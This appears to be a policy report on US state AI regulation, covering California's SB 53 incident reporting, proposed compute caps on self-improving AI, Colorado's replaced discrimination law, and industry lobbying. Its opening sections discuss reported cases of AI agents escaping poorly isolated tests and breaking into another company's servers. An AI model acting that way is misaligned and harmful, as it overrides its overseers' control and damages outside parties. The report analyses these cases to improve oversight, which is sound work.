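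"Speed" here refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power a developer could devote to this work and require it to wait before using a new model internally to train others. OES would review both limits every three months. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

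Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the bill would let OES require that a minimum share of computing be used to reduce risk, but only after the office makes formal findings and considers less burdensome options. The legislature, whose session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, has not yet considered the bill.

The bill goes far beyond SB 53, but as these accounts describe it, it does not close the gap that the break-in exposed. The state would not learn from a report on computing power that agents had entered somebody else's servers. The agents escaped because of a badly isolated test and poor monitoring, and a developer could make both mistakes while staying under a computing limit. The waiting period comes closer to addressing the gap, because it might give a developer time to find out that a new model behaves badly before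 relying on it. But that would depend on how the developer used the time, and a dangerous test could still take place during the wait.

Other proposals from the same day may be more relevant. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that would set safety standards, strengthen human oversight, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily halt work on self-improving AI. A standard for isolating and monitoring dangerous tests would directly address what happened in July.

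The monthly reports' figures on computing power, especially if they separated out internal testing, would also give some measure of how much opportunity there was for incidents, which SB 53 lacks. If incidents doubled while the computing used in tests grew fivefold, control might be improving even though the total number of incidents was rising.

### Failure, or an experiment that worked?

The case against SB 53 is that it created a reporting system for dangerous AI incidents, but the most prominent AI incident of the law's first year did not qualify for reporting. All public information about that incident came from other sources, so the law failed if its main purpose was to bring such incidents to light.

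Critics who credit voluntary disclosure overrate it. OpenAI's announcement was only partly a free choice, because Hugging Face already knew and could have made the incident public itself. OpenAI was much freer to stay silent about incidents that no outsider had noticed, and according to the state's figures, most of the 80 or so incidents became public only after the state demanded an answer. Some of them may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have been preparing to publish more. But the record gives no reason to think that a developer's goodwill can replace a duty to report.

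Supporters of state experiments can point to how quickly people responded. OpenAI proposed a fix within a month of its announcement, and Newsom asked for advice on another in September. Officials also learned something about which rules work, which has rarely happened with these laws. They didn't need a control group, because they applied the definition to a real event that it failed to cover, and anyone who reads the four categories can see which words were responsible. A national law with the same wording would have had the same gap nationwide, and Congress might well have taken longer to fix it.

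That is a fair argument, but the correction depended on luck. A reporting rule that is too narrow leaves no record of what it misses. California learned of this gap because the agents attacked a company that noticed and the event then became public. If the agents had spent those days on a server that nobody was watching, OES would have received no report and the rule would have looked fine. Dozens of smaller failures could have gone unreported for years in the same way. A state that wants to learn from its own law needs some way to find incidents that fall below the reporting threshold, such as occasional audits of a developer's internal incident log.

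The gap was also partly known before the break-in. Lawmakers in California and New York had considered wider definitions and narrowed them before their laws took effect. The break-in added evidence to that debate. By the end of 2026, one company had admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and two of its competitors had disclosed similar cases. This made it harder to dismiss a clause on near misses as a rule for imaginary events, as a critic could have done in 2025.

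The experimentalist claim also requires somebody to revise a rule, not just propose a revision, and nobody had done so by the time Becker introduced his bill, 139 days after OpenAI's announcement. Attention has also moved from the reporting rule to much more ambitious ideas about the speed of AI development, which will be harder to pass. A legislature could spend 2027 arguing about computing limits and leave the words "death or bodily injury" unchanged. New York and Illinois are due to start collecting reports in January under the definition that did not cover the July case. If they widen it because of what happened in California, that will be good evidence that states learn from each other, and considerably better evidence than their copying the definition in the first place.

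California could fix most of the problem with a small amendment requiring a report whenever a model leaves its test environment or enters someone else's system without authorization, even if no one is hurt. OES would then have to read many reports about minor events, but it could limit that burden by asking for a full report within days on serious incidents and a short monthly list of the rest.

The number of reported incidents would also be useful, because losses of control in testing seem common enough to show a trend. If a developer could expect 80 independent incidents a year, chance alone would usually move the total by about nine, so a fall to 40 would be a real improvement. In practice, the total is less reliable because one flaw can cause several incidents, and a developer that improves its monitoring of tests will find more incidents at first.

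California would have to define a single incident before collecting any figures. The totals for OpenAI are already easy to confuse. The company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents and notified 100 outside organizations, while the complaint counts more than 80 losses of control. Focal News reports 79 incidents besides the one at Hugging Face, including cases in which models only reached outside networks. Depending on the definition, an attack by 700 agents on one company could count as one incident or 700.

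## What did Colorado learn from a law it replaced before it took effect?

A real break-in exposed the gap in California's reporting rule, but Colorado's legislators had no comparable incident to learn from when they rewrote a much broader AI law in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to take effect. They had spent two years learning which rules businesses and consumer groups would both accept, but they couldn't tell whether the rules reduced discrimination because no company had yet had to follow them.

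### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which were those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The size of the model did not matter. The rules would have covered a chatbot if an employer used it to rank job applicants, but not if it only suggested recipes.

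The act divided the duties between developers, who make or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it. Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants. The company would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination when customers used the tool as intended. It would also have had to give documents on the tool's training data, limitations and bias testing to the chain. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

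The supermarket chain would have had its own duty of reasonable care. It would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, repeated every year and after any major change to the tool. It would have had to tell applicants about the tool before using it, give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the program and the assessments under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025).

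If the act had run for a few years, it would have produced some of the evidence that this debate lacked. Each impact assessment would have had to cover known risks of discrimination and any measures the company used to judge the tool's performance. Companies would have had to keep the assessments for at least three years and give them to the attorney general on demand. The public would not have seen them, but the state could have compared one employer's results with another's.

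### Two years of trying to change it

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, despite reservations he explained in an accompanying letter. Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* quotes his complaint that it created "a complex compliance regime". He also asked Congress for a national approach that would preempt differing state rules. Before signing, he told reporters that the February 2026 start date left "ample time" for improvements, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

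The state's technology association complained that the definition of AI could cover all software and that people could appeal any decision they disliked. By contrast, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions were weak and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets too generous.

In June 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, publicly committed to revising the law. They wanted to narrow its definition of AI and have the attorney general investigate problems after they occurred, instead of requiring companies to make disclosures in advance.

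A task force of legislators, business representatives, consumer advocates and academics then met six times. It heard from groups including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and several state agencies. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how likely the members were to agree on them. They agreed on a few minor points. They firmly disagreed about the duty of care, the meaning of "substantial factor", the small-business exemption, the right to appeal, and whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the state took action. The report shows clearly who objected to what, but it contains no cost estimates or measurements of discrimination.

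An attempt to amend the act failed in the spring of 2025, and so did a last-minute attempt to postpone it. Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, counts four competing bills and cites an Axios analysis that found more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill alone.

Negotiators thought they had a deal on Sunday, August 24, but it fell apart on Monday, mainly over "joint and several" liability, which lets an injured person collect the full damages from any party at fault. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the applicant could still collect all of it from the developer, which would then have to recover the other $70,000 from the employer. Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite and moved the start date to June 30, 2026. Representative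 Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill to protest the delay.

Legislators replaced the law less than nine months after Simon concluded that it had shown it could last and that wholesale changes were becoming practically impossible.

### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in federal court. xAI develops a general-purpose model, Grok, but the act could have reached it if, for example, employers used Grok to screen applicants. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four grounds:

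- **Free speech.** xAI argued that the act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), it said developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".
- **Interstate commerce.** xAI said Colorado was regulating work done entirely in other states.
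- **Vagueness.** xAI said that key terms were too unclear to follow.
- **Equal protection.** The act did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to widen its pool of applicants for the sake of diversity or to redress past discrimination. xAI said this favored some groups over others.

Part of xAI's vagueness claim looks weak. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI complained that the act left "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" undefined. The act defines the first two at length but not the third. The commerce claim also has to overcome the Supreme Court's pork ruling, which rejected an almost automatic ban on state laws with effects in other states. The equal protection claim was a greater threat because the Justice Department took it up. Two weeks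 after xAI sued, the department moved to join the case, objecting to both the diversity exception and the requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparities, and the court let it in.

The court also granted the two sides' joint request to suspend enforcement. HR Dive reports that xAI was to file an amended complaint or ask for an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

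### What the new law drops, keeps and adds

Rodriguez's replacement bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), went from introduction to signature in 13 days. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the legislature's record, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
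| Risk management program | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Yearly and after major changes | None | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | None | Dropped |
| Public summaries on company websites | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Includes bias testing | Uses, training data, limitations and instructions | Kept, but thinner |
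| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons for it | The decision and the system's part in it, within 30 days | Softened |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Kept, with a new limit |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that found and fixed the problem themselves | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 | Expanded |
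| Fault in discrimination lawsuits | Not covered | Split according to each company's share | Added |
| Enforcement statistics | None | Yearly from January 2028 | Added |

The new law also regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" AI. The new term covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about an individual. It includes simple scoring formulas that might not have counted as AI, but excludes systems that use no personal data. The new law also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions. It removes the exemption for small deployers too, but this matters little because it also removes the duties they were exempt from.

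Colorado's new law covers a system if it "materially influences" a decision, a test that seems, if anything, narrower than the old one. Under the 2024 act, an output only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Under the new law, it must be more than a minor factor and must actually affect the outcome. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the law firm Mintz thinks the new test is wider, but the two texts do not clearly support that.

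### Rules, litigation and enforcement before January 2027

The new duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The attorney general published proposed rules on August 11, 2026, and scheduled a hearing for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The deadline for adopting the rules on explanations, corrections and human review is also January 1, so companies could get the final details on the day they have to start complying.

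According to Mills, the lawsuit was still going in October, with enforcement suspended. xAI's original complaint attacked the 2024 act, so xAI would need to amend the complaint to challenge the new law. The new law drops the duty of care and the diversity exception, which were the main targets of the equal protection claim. A narrower free speech claim could survive because the new law still requires companies to give explanations.

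The new law's date clause postpones most of the act until January 1, 2027, apparently including the repeal of the old text. Read literally, the clause means that the 2024 duties began on June 30, 2026, and will last six months. The suspension has kept this from mattering much, and most commentators treat the old law as gone.

The attorney general must report each January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office filed and how many companies received a chance to fix a violation. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day period for fixing violations, which expires at the start of 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports. Governments won't be able to tell from these counts whether employers or lenders treated people more fairly.

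### What evidence drove the change?

Polis and Rodriguez were in office throughout, so no election explains the replacement. The cost estimates on record were forecasts. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that the state's budget director expected the 2024 act to cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year, while Polis put it at up to $6 million. The replacement law included $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the law's first budget year, but this isn't comparable with the earlier figures, which covered the whole state government. None of these figures measures the cost to businesses or the benefit to applicants and tenants.

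Rodriguez introduced the replacement 22 days after xAI sued, but the lawsuit did not start the process, because he and Polis had promised a revision nearly two years earlier. The suit and the Justice Department's support for it may have affected the timing and wording of the replacement, particularly the removal of the diversity exception. The replacement did not end federal criticism. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still singled out the Colorado law.

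Industry pressure is the best documented of the possible influences on the new law. Simon noted in 2025 that companies had won no reduction in the original act's scope, no big exemptions and no protection from liability. The 2026 act gave them some of each. For example, a developer is not liable under the act's fault-sharing section when a customer uses its system in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to.

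Still, the act drew support from both sides. Its co-sponsors include Titone, who had protested against the delay, and Michael Carter, who had sponsored a rival bill backed by industry. It also settles the dispute that sank the August 2025 deal. Courts are to divide fault between developers and deployers, the act creates no new joint and several liability, and neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Legislators did learn something, but it was about which liability rule nearly everyone could vote for.

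### Refinement or retreat?

The new law is arguably a refinement because it keeps the parts an individual would notice. A rejected applicant still learns that a computer was involved, and can correct mistakes and ask for a person to review the decision. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes a supporter who thought the bill struck "an appropriate balance". Discrimination also remains illegal under the state's older civil rights laws, and the new act makes clear that using automated technology does not excuse it. Rodriguez himself told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

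The 2026 act is arguably a retreat because it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones. Each rejected applicant can get an explanation of one decision, but only someone who compares the two groups can see the bias. The 2024 act would have required employers to analyze that risk every year. A careful employer might still do so without the requirement, for fear of a lawsuit.

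On balance, the new law retreats from prevention, though its changes to consumer rights can fairly be called refinements. By removing the impact assessments and the reports of discovered discrimination, legislators also gave up the two provisions most likely to have shown how common discrimination was and whether the law reduced it.

### Did other states follow Colorado?

Colorado's approach drew on earlier proposals. Rodriguez said his bill was influenced by Connecticut's 2024 bill, which failed after the state's governor reportedly threatened a veto. Scherer traced the Colorado bill to model legislation written by Workday, a company that sells hiring software. Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado, and that it hoped other states would align with the result.

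Connecticut eventually passed a broad AI law of its own, signed on June 2, 2026, less than three weeks after Colorado's replacement. According to Mills, it puts most of the burden on deployers and requires developers to give them the information they need, as Colorado's law does. Mills calls this the emerging model for state AI laws, but one similar law is weak evidence for that. Mills also wrongly lists impact assessments and risk programs among the new Colorado duties. The idea was already circulating in Connecticut in 2024, so the resemblance may owe as much to Connecticut's own earlier work as to Colorado's.

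Other states chose narrower rules. Mintz contrasts Colorado with California, whose regulations focus on systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment. Simon argues that industry weakened Texas's AI law until violations were nearly impossible to prove. In Colorado at least, the stated objections to the 2024 model were its complexity, its cost and the risk of a patchwork of laws. None of these objections was based on how the law had worked, and no other state could have had that evidence, because the law never took effect.

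### What carries over to frontier models

Most of this has little bearing on catastrophic risk, since hiring software and frontier models raise different problems, but the timing is relevant. Colorado gave companies more than 20 months to prepare and then added five more. Polis saw that time as a chance to improve the law, but nobody tried the law out, so two years of lobbying produced no evidence of how it would work. California began enforcing SB 53 about three months after Newsom signed it, and within seven months a real incident had exposed a flaw in it. A short wait is easier to justify for a few very large developers than for every business that screens applicants. Illinois has left about a year and a half before its first audits, and could avoid Colorado's mistake by asking one or two developers to undergo a voluntary trial audit in 2027 and publish what the auditors had trouble checking.

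Colorado's way of handling disputed definitions is also worth copying. The legislature kept a general phrase, "materially influence", and authorized the attorney general to clarify it by rule with examples, presumptions and objective indicators. California could do the same for "critical safety incident". Officials could then add an example after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for a new statute.

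Colorado's division of duties only partly suits frontier models. It makes sense to require a frontier developer to tell business customers about a model's known limitations, because those customers cannot discover them all themselves. But Colorado's liability rule protects a developer when somebody uses its system in an unintended way, which is reasonable when a customer misapplies a hiring tool. For a frontier model, the feared cases include a terrorist using it to make a weapon and the model escaping its developer's control, and no developer intends or advertises either. A state that copied Colorado's rule into a frontier law would excuse developers in the cases the law was meant to prevent.

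## Do developers exploit the differences between state laws?

Developers have lobbied hard to make one state's lighter law the model for stricter states, but there is no known case of a developer moving, splitting itself up or holding back a model to escape a state frontier law. Critics of state regulation warn about all of these forms of compliance arbitrage. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers aren't trying them, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and some would leave no public trace.

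| What a developer could do | What makes it difficult | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Move its headquarters or staff | Most duties apply wherever the company is based | None |
| Withhold a model from a state | Lost sales | None |
| Stop training just below 10^26 operations | A weaker model; later training also counts | None, though outsiders could easily miss one |
| Keep revenue below $500 million, or split into several companies | Lost growth; affiliates' revenue also counts | None |
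| Use a model only inside the company | Lost sales; large developers must still report the risks | None with this motive |
| Lobby for the weakest text to become the common one | Rival lobbyists, legislators and voters | Several |

### Moving, withdrawing and staying small

A developer gains little by moving to another state, because a state's law applies to developers that offer their products there. A developer that left San Francisco for Austin would still have to publish its framework and report incidents to California as long as it did business in California. Opponents of state AI laws agree. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complain that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws" wherever they have their headquarters.

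SB 53's whistleblower rules may be an exception, since employment law usually depends on where a person works. A developer that moved its safety team to New York might escape California's special protections for those employees, and New York's act has none. But moving a team to make retaliation easier would be expensive, and many specialists would probably refuse to leave California, which has 32 of the top 50 AI companies (Rumage, 2025, *Trump Wants to Stop AI Regulation. These States Have Other Ideas*).

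Withholding a model would cost even more. A developer that takes in $500 million a year nationwide would lose about $200 million of it by leaving California, New York and Illinois, if its sales match the lawmakers' estimate that those states make up about 40% of the market. The duties it would avoid are mostly paperwork.

A developer could instead try to stay below the compute threshold, though later training counts toward the total. Once a developer qualifies because of a particular model, it stays covered for that model, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. If many developers were avoiding the threshold, their models would bunch just below 10^26 operations, with a gap just above. Outsiders cannot properly check for this pattern without the companies' figures.

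The little evidence available suggests that they don't. The three models that Epoch AI tracked above the threshold in May 2026 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic had already published a framework under SB 53 five months earlier. Either Anthropic had a larger model than Epoch AI knew about or it complied without having to. In either case, a company trying to avoid the law would not have published a framework.

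California's revenue threshold leaves a wider gap. Lapowsky points out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that New York's original bill would have covered a developer that had spent $100 million on training even if it had hardly any customers, while California exempts such a company from the heavier duties. California's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would first face those duties in January 2028. The law itself allows this delay, so the lab would not have to exploit anything to get it.

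Splitting a company in two would do little to help a developer avoid the law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates. If a developer put its research in one company and its sales in another under the same owner, the law would still count their combined revenue. An independent lab that trained models for a large customer might stay under the threshold, but the customer would have to give up control of the lab.

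Finally, a developer could avoid the transparency report by keeping a model internal, since the report is due only when a model is released. A large developer would still have to send California summaries of the risks from internal use. A smaller one would not, so a well-funded lab with little revenue could use a dangerous model extensively and tell the state almost nothing unless a reportable incident occurred. If a developer did hold back a model, its motive would be hard to establish. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, for example, but the model's reported skill at finding software flaws explains that decision much better than any state law does.

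### The California effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread, which he called the "California effect" after the state's limits on car exhaust. Congress allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 it tightened the national limits to about California's level and again let California set stricter ones. Carmakers needed Californian buyers, and once they had designed cleaner cars they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete to attract companies by offering lenient laws, as critics accused Delaware of doing with its rules for corporations.

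Vogel argues that strict rules tend to spread when the strict state has a valuable market and complying costs little compared with losing it. They also spread more easily if companies that already comply want their rivals to face the same rule. Anu Bradford, a law professor who applied the idea to the European Union as the "Brussels effect", added two conditions. The company must be unable to escape the rule by moving, and making a separate product for the strict market must be impractical. If the regulated activity can easily move, lenient states have the advantage.

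SB 53 meets these conditions unusually well. A developer cannot move its California customers to another state, and it trains one model for the whole country and publishes one framework for everyone. Its staff also find it simpler to follow one safety procedure than three. A state law that banned a dangerous kind of training within the state's borders would be much weaker, because a developer could rent computers elsewhere.

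However, the California effect is when strict rules in one place lead other places to strengthen theirs. California's text had that effect in Illinois, which had no frontier law before, but it weakened a stricter bill in New York. The same pressure for a single rule led to different results because the states started from different positions. Companies that have to comply with California's law anyway will support copies of it and oppose anything that goes further.

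### What does a violation cost?

Most developers probably risk less from SB 53's penalties than from the other consequences of breaking it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.004% for one that takes in $25 billion.

If the smaller developer's framework promised a safety test that would delay a new model by a week, and the delay cost it a fifth of that week's sales, the developer would lose about $1.9 million. Skipping the test would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out and impose the maximum penalty for one violation. When a duty costs less than the penalty, the chance of detection matters more. A developer that could save $300,000 by ignoring a duty would gain money on average unless the state had at least a 30% chance of catching it. Several violations would raise the total penalty,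 but California has no routine audits to find them.

Other consequences could be much more expensive. A developer that breaks a public safety promise gives evidence to anyone who sues it, including under older laws with broader remedies. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court orders that would change how the company works, as well as the profits from the alleged conduct. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. That case is unrelated to the frontier laws, but it shows how many officials can sue a developer without them.

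Reputation matters too, at least to the companies' political staff. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that a government role in safety "gives confidence to the public" about AI. A developer seen cheating on a light law would also make a stricter one more likely.

It is less clear that customers would punish a developer. The study of a large retailer's data breach found no decline in sales afterward, and most chatbot users have probably never read the developer's safety framework. Businesses that build products on a model have more reason to care, and they can write safety terms into their contracts. It is uncertain how strongly any of this influences frontier developers, so a state would be unwise to rely on it instead of a meaningful penalty.

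### OpenAI and Anthropic make their proposals

OpenAI began by asking the Trump administration to preempt the state laws in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). After the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, OpenAI turned to California.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had either signed the European Code of Practice or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under this proposal, it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

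Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal experts could run tests that a state could not, including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned that a liability regime could push small developers out of California, but he did not name any that had left.

The European half of the request was reasonable, because the Code covers more risks than SB 53 and requires much of the same work. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the Code, but the final version is still fairly demanding. The federal half was much less reasonable, because an agreement to let an agency test models does not necessarily require a company to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the whole request "regulatory arbitrage", which is a fair description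 of the federal half.

California granted only a small part of the request, a clause that lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Rumage reports that after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased with this "pathway to harmonization".

Anthropic took a different approach and proposed its own law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). The proposal would require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it and publish a system card for each model. It would also make lying about compliance illegal. The company opposed detailed government standards, arguing that methods of testing models go out of date within months.

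The final text of SB 53 has a structure similar to Anthropic's proposal, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The proposal suited Anthropic, which already did most of what it called for and would benefit if its competitors had to do the same. But Anthropic did not simply ask for the weakest possible rules. It suggested thresholds such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. The spending threshold would have covered a rich lab with no customers, which the heavier duties in all three state laws do not.

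### How New York's bill came to match California's

The clearest case of companies pushing for a weaker common text is the campaign over RAISE. At first, many of them wanted no law at all. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported in November that the trade groups NetChoice and American Innovators Network were pressing Hochul to reject the bill after failing to stop it in the legislature. American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE.

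The fallback was to copy California's SB 53. AI companies and startups were urging New York to match it more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). On December 9, Hochul sent the legislature a version that replaced all of RAISE with California's text, nearly word for word. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

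It is harder to show that the lobbying caused this. Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, who both wanted changes, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of RAISE had also held one, which raised $250,000 according to Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations don't affect the governor's decisions. Hochul also had reasons apart from the lobbying to prefer California's text, since another Democratic governor had just signed it and Trump was about to issue his order against state AI laws.

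Her proposal went further than some in the industry had asked. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred parts of RAISE to SB 53, although the group later called the alignment of the two laws "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025).

Legislators won back some of the original bill within days. Hochul's draft used California's 15-day reporting deadline and capped the penalty for any violation at $1 million, but the final law has a 72-hour deadline and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Companies had made California's law the starting point for the negotiations, but they could not stop New York from adding to it.

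### "Reverse federalism"

By 2026 OpenAI had turned this approach into a national plan. Lehane told Politico's Bordelon (2026, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*) that he wanted the big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He called this "reverse federalism" and modeled it on the technology industry's success with privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, particularly because they did not let individuals sue.

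Livermore warned that an industry also learns from states' policy experiments how to get what it wants. OpenAI's lobbyists used what other companies had learned from one set of state laws to shape the next.

Lapowsky explains that the comparison with privacy has a limit. A state that copies a privacy law gives its residents new rights, whereas a state that copies SB 53 mostly repeats duties developers already have in California. The main gain is a second attorney general who can enforce them. Supporters of stricter rules therefore get little from each new copy, while OpenAI gets closer to its national standard.

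Still, OpenAI has not always pushed for the weakest text. It endorsed the Illinois bill in May 2026, and in July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the core elements states should share. The common text OpenAI supports is stricter than the one it could have had in 2025. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, told Bordelon that the company had consistently worked to weaken state laws. Both accounts could be true, if OpenAI fights new requirements until they look likely to pass and then asks other states to go no further.

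Lehane was open about wanting states to stop experimenting with frontier safety rules. He warned of "policy creep" beyond the core elements, and wrote that states should continue to serve as laboratories of democracy in other areas, such as protecting young people and energy policy. Following this advice would reduce compliance costs, but it would also settle the rules before anyone knows whether they work.

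### Spending on elections

AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

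*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote RAISE and was running for Congress. The $21.3 million is more than 21 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Bores lost in June (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026), though the spending may not have decided the result.

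Such spending is partly meant to frighten other politicians. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week that Hochul rewrote his bill, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the group had scared her. The advertisement probably came too late to affect the draft she sent back that Tuesday, but the three-month campaign described by the San Francisco Public Press could have affected it.

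If the aim was to deter other states, it did not work in Illinois, where the House passed the country's strictest frontier law by 110 to 0 in May, at the height of the campaign against Bores. By the fall Leading the Future was struggling. Hashim and Irwin found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, mainly because of data centers and the threat to jobs.

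### What does the patchwork cost?

Defenders of this lobbying usually argue that a patchwork of state laws would be ruinously expensive. Opponents of state laws have published some very large cost estimates, but almost none of them concern laws on frontier models.

Crenshaw and Richards based the Chamber of Commerce's figures on another group's forecast that Colorado's 2024 act would lower productivity in the state by 1%. They applied the same loss to the whole country and used an economic model to estimate 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030. When they assumed instead that small businesses would invest slightly less in AI, they estimated 92,000 lost jobs. Both estimates depend on the Colorado act, which covered hiring, lending and similar decisions. The state replaced it before any company had to follow it.

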